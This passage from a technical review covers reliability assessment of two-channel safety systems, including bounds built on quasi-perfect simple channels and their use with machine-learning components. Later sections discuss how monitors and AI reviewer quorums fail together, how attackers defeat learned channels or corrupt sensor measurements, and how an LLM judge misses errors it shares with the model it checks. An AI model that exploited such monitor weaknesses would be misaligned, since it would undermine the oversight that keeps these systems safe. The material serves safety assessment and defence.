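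In Popov's example, channel A has an expected pfd of about 10⁻³, the probability that B is imperfect is 0.5, and the system faces 5,000 test demands. Suppose A fails once, which would not be surprising, and B handles that demand correctly. Because an imperfect B could not have done so, the assessor must go from 50% belief that B is perfect to certainty, and conclude that the system will never fail. If B fails once instead, the assessor must conclude that B is imperfect and that the system is only as reliable as A. An assessor who records only whether the whole system failed would count both runs as failure-free.

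Popov finds that the updated beliefs remain conservative when neither channel fails in testing. The tests may still provide no evidence about whether B is perfect. In the most pessimistic version of the prior, an imperfect B fails on exactly the same demands as A, so a run with no failures is equally likely whether or not B is perfect. The probability of perfection then stays at 0.5, although Popov states that it rises.

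Popov mainly criticises Littlewood and Rushby's assumption, but also later work, including the 2017 paper. That paper requires percentiles of pfdA and of the shares θ and α, although Popov describes it as modelling the system as a whole and requiring percentiles of the system's pfd. The assessor updates beliefs about B using only B's own tests, and the prior for B does not involve A. If A fails in testing, the assessor's estimate of pfdA rises and pnqpB stays the same. The paper uses the worst-case assumption only afterwards, to put an upper limit on how often the system fails. The limit holds even if nobody believes the worst case, so a failure of A does not lead to the absurd conclusion that the system is perfect.

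A single failure of B is still a serious problem for the 2017 method, because it shows that B is not perfect, and perfect programs are the only ones credited in the formula for G. The system's bound then returns to the bound for channel A. Yet quasi-perfection is meant to tolerate very rare failures. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁷ easily meets an ε of 10⁻⁶, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in ten million tests. If it does, the assessor would give it no credit.

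Popov is also right that testing both channels on the same demands provides information that separate assessments lack. Demands on which A fails and B succeeds are direct evidence that the second channel helps.

### Evidence from earlier products

The 2017 method uses channel B's own tests only to filter the programs in the urn, so those tests provide no estimate of θ. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, looked for evidence about θ in earlier products from the same development process. Suppose k such products have each passed n demands. A product passes either because it is perfect, with probability θ, or because it is imperfect but reliable enough to pass, with probability R. The chance that all k products pass is therefore (θ + R)ᵏ. This depends only on the sum of θ and R, so the assessor cannot use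 the records to distinguish perfect products from merely reliable ones. The same difficulty caused the stall for a single program.

When an assessor has very limited prior beliefs, good records can even increase doubt. In one example, the assessor has 5% doubt that θ is at least 0.9 and states one percentile for R. After ten products with no failures, the doubt rises to 5.7%. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a process that makes slightly fewer than 90% perfect products, but whose other products are all reliable enough to pass the tests. Good records therefore make this process more probable relative to the alternatives.

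Zhao and colleagues avoid this by requiring a second percentile for θ and a ceiling on R that the assessor considers certain. With a ceiling of 0.0095, ten products reduce the 5% doubt to 2.1%, and fifty reduce it to 0.05%. With a ceiling of 0.0999, ten products leave the doubt at 5.2%. To get the reductions under the lower ceiling, the assessor must be certain that fewer than one product in a hundred is imperfect but reliable, which is a lot to ask because the assessor cannot establish this from the failure records.

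Zhao and colleagues doubt that a company would have as many as fifty similar products. One product installed at many plants could provide more records, but these would not support the two-channel bound, because they would show how likely B is to be imperfect at a randomly chosen plant, while pfdA refers to one particular plant.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat successive demands as independent, which is less plausible for simulated demands run one after another than for a reactor's real ones. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that failures may cluster, for example because a first failure corrupts the software's internal state or because successive inputs stay within a range that the software handles wrongly. Their model therefore has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance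 that one failure follows another.

Clustering makes a failure-free run less informative. If nine in ten failures are immediately followed by another, clusters begin about a tenth as often as independent failures would at the same overall rate. Ten million failure-free demands therefore provide about as much evidence as one million independent ones. In the 2017 example with a θ of 0.2222, the system bound would rise from 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

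Salako and Zhao let the assessor state the strength of the assessor's doubt about independence, then look for the worst prior consistent with it. They find that unless the assessor has enough confidence in the software before testing begins, even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. In some scenarios, a run without failures leaves the assessor less confident than a run with a few failures would, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which a failure-free run cannot provide. They also identify conditions in which assuming independence makes little difference to the result.

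## What the method implies for redundancy in machine-learning systems

The 2017 paper does not discuss machine learning, but its main theorem makes no assumption about how engineers build channel A. The bound should therefore also hold when A is a neural network, though Zhao and colleagues do not claim this.

### Two learned channels or one simple one

Suppose a developer has a neural network that decides when a vehicle must brake, with a pfd of 10⁻³. The developer could add redundancy by training a second network with the same pfd. If the two failed independently, they would fail together on one demand in a million. Without evidence of independence, the developer can guarantee only that the pair fails no more often than one network alone, so the guaranteed pfd is still 10⁻³.

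The developer could instead add a simple channel B that engineers can verify, such as a rule that brakes when radar shows an obstacle closer than the stopping distance. With an ε of 10⁻⁶ and a pnqpB of 10⁻², Theorem 1 gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

This is about 90 times lower than the guarantee for two networks, provided that the assessor can justify the figures for B.

Two networks might do better than this in practice. They would match it if the second network failed on 1.1% of the demands that the first fails on, which is eleven times its overall failure rate. They would do better only if the correlation between their failures stayed below about 0.01. An assessor could test the pair directly, but would need about 270,000 representative demands without a joint failure to have 95% confidence in a pfd of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Retraining either network would require new tests.

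A learned component suits the role of channel A because that role requires only an estimate of how often the channel fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues, including Zhao, developed a way to make such an estimate in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They measure the probability of misclassification per random input, which is a classifier's equivalent of pfd. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often inputs from each cell arise in use and how often the network misclassifies them. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

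Dong and colleagues first tested the method on a network that classified points on a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The network was wrong on 1.8% of its test data, while the method estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%. One possible reason for the gap is that the method labels a cell without data by a vote among the network's own predictions. If the network gets most of such a cell wrong, the method counts those errors as correct answers. The method also assumes that the data match the operational profile, which Dong and colleagues admit may not hold, because developers usually collect balanced training data. Their printed upper bound, also 0.49%, looks too low, since their formula gives about 0.9% for the variance they report.

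Channel B has to meet a much higher standard, and engineers have no established way to prove that a large network meets its requirements. Dong and colleagues note that developers can very rarely make a network robust to every small change in every input.

For a learned channel, urn B can be a real population, since a developer can train many networks by the same process. But if nearly all of these networks fail on a few demands in a thousand, pnqpB is close to one and the bound is no better than pfdA.

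### How often models fail together

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer infrastructure, such as deleting a copy of a database. Its results come from a simulation, not from real models. The paper also specifies a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models but reports no runs on it.

If a change needs the approval of all three reviewers, any one can block it, so the group works like a 1-out-of-3 safety system. In the simulation, three different models that saw the same corrupted evidence approved 72.7% of unsafe changes, compared with 74.4% for three copies of one model. When the three copies had separate sources of evidence, they approved 0.1%.

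These figures mostly follow from He and Yu's assumptions. If bad evidence misleads each reviewer about nine times in ten, it will mislead all three about 73% of the time. The simulation does illustrate how different models can still fail together when they all depend on the same faulty sensor or database.

Real models also share mistakes when the evidence is sound. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different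 companies and had different architectures.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A learned checker can therefore miss the errors it shares with the model it checks.

Two models could always agree when both are wrong but rarely be wrong together, so agreement on wrong answers does not show how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what an assessor needs. It considers the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, and compares how often both give the same wrong answer with a baseline estimated from other models.

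For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right, so all fifteen were wrong on the other 1.6%. If errors were independent, even fifteen models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only about three questions in 100,000.

A majority vote among the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A legal question has no safe default answer comparable to shutting down a reactor, so the user has to know which model is right.

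Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from events that surprise every forecaster. If the failures of two channels, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, had a correlation of 0.77, both channels would fail together on about 7.7 demands in 10,000, so the second channel would hardly help.

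These studies tested models that were often wrong on hard questions, not safety channels that rarely fail. Two braking networks that each fail once in a thousand demands might behave differently. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies fail independently, just as Knight and Leveson's experiment made it unsafe to assume this of programs written by different people.

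### Monitors and false alarms

Many learned systems act continuously instead of on demand. Littlewood and Rushby extended their argument to such systems by having channel A perform all the system's functions while a simple monitor, channel B, checks for violations of a safety property. When the monitor raises an alarm, other equipment ignores A's output and either takes over or compensates for the loss of A.

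The arrangement can fail in two ways. The monitor may miss a dangerous failure of A, or it may raise a false alarm while A is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby bound the two rates separately:

rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + FA × PB1

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + FB2 × PB2.

FA is the rate at which A violates the safety property, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations. PB2 is the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms, and FB2 is the rate at which it does so if it can. M₁ and M₂ cover failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor.

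For example, if a learned controller violates its safety property once in 1,000 hours and PB1 is 10⁻³, their product is one missed failure in a million hours. But if both channels rely on the same sensor, and it fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, M₁ is ten times that product, and improving the monitor will make little difference.

Only the monitor can cause false alarms, so making A more reliable does not reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ where false alarms have serious consequences. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, a PB2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

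Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents on Airbus aircraft that show why both false alarms and missed warnings matter. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their electronic flight displays went blank. The aircraft had rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor was programmed to treat as impossible, so the monitor registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset. In 2005, two engines of an A340 ran out of fuel even though other tanks still had plenty. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

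Assessing a monitor from the vehicle's driving record is also difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. They also show that if the record counts failures without separating misses from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

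In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two misses and two false alarms. The monitor may be useful, but it is certainly not perfect, so it does not improve Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The assessor would need to know how often it misses the learned system's particular failures. Those failures and the monitor's misses may not be independent, because a scene that causes the driving system to fail may also cause the monitor to fail.

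### Zhao's later work on autonomous vehicles

Zhao's later work also gives simple channels an important role. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues asked how far an autonomous vehicle must drive without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. They put the human rate at 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A standard calculation gives 275 million miles for 95% confidence.

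Zhao and colleagues then considered an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver. This assessor needs only 69 million miles of driving. They suggest that such confidence could come from backing up the learned driving system with simple safety channels that do not use machine learning and are easier to verify. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the standard calculation requires.

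The 69 million miles of road tests raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the case for safety has to exist before the tests begin. Zhao and colleagues say that ways to support such strong prior beliefs still need investigation. Their calculation also treats the vehicle as a whole, so evidence about the simple channels enters through the assessor's prior belief rather than through a bound that combines pfdA and pnqpB.

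In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, including Popov and Strigini, examined how developers test vehicles in selected dangerous situations. These tests may find faults quickly, but they do not give a failure probability unless the tester knows how often each situation arises on the road. Likewise, a high score on a set of difficult scenarios does not by itself give the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a learned channel A.

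### When the demands change

A channel can stop being quasi-perfect when the mix of demands changes. Suppose channel B fails on only one kind of demand, which arises once in ten million demands. Its pfd is then 10⁻⁷, below an ε of 10⁻⁶. If the system moves to a place where that kind arises once in a thousand demands, the unchanged channel's pfd rises to 10⁻³, a thousand times ε.

A channel that is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense may still have faults, as long as the demands that would trigger them never arise in its present environment. Those demands could arise in a new environment, so the channel is certain to stay perfect only if it has no faults on any possible demand.

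In a vehicle, the demands on the safety channel can change even if the roads do not. The learned driving system creates many of the dangerous situations that the safety channel must handle, and Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that retraining the driving system changes how often each kind arises. A better driving system could fail less often overall but more often in ways that the safety channel handles badly.

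One of the main attractions of a simple channel is that the safety case could rest on it alone, so developers could retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers learned controllers and language-model planners whose proposed actions must pass through a verified gate. It argues that a widely used way of certifying such gates does not allow this.

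The 2020 study shows how much new testing a change might require. Suppose a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles in one city and its developer wants to make the same claim in another. An assessor who is 99% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in the second city needs about 19 million more miles there, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version of the vehicle in the same city.

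An attacker can do more damage than a move to a new city, because an attacker does not choose demands at random. If someone can reliably find inputs that defeat the learned channel, its effective pfd is one. In the earlier example, the bound would then rise from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻². That figure holds only if the attacker cannot also find the rare inputs on which a quasi-perfect B fails. If B had no faults at all, it would still protect the system as long as its sensor readings were correct.

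The attacker may also tamper with those sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control of mobile networks, argues that existing guarantees for monitors assume measurement errors are absent or random. When an attacker deliberately corrupts the measurements, a measured error rate no longer describes how the monitor will fail.

### Where a simple channel is hard to build

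Littlewood and Rushby consider 1-out-of-2 systems most suitable for applications with a safe state. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch off, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. If a system that gives medical advice refuses to answer, the refusal may harm the patient.

The simple channel also needs a rule it can check. "Keep the coolant below this temperature" is easy to state and measure, while "do not give misleading legal advice" is not. If recognising the danger takes as much judgement as the original task, the checker may need to be a learned system too. It could then no longer be called quasi-perfect, and it may share the first system's mistakes.

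A proof can show that a monitor follows its specification, but not that the specification describes the real danger. The A300's monitor, for example, did exactly what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitored property may match the event it stands for on some demands but not on others, so an assessor must estimate how often it matches instead of assuming it always does. Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, is meant to expose such weaknesses. Salako and Muhammad say it requires more rigorous evidence for autonomous systems and explicit treatment of anything that could defeat the argument.

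In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the limited performance of verifiable monitors as a major bottleneck in autonomous vehicles. They let the monitor use the learned system's outputs, which designs of this kind usually forbid, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantees still hold. To apply the 2017 bound to such a design, an assessor would have to show that the monitor (channel B) remains quasi-perfect even when the outputs it receives from the learned system (channel A) are wrong.
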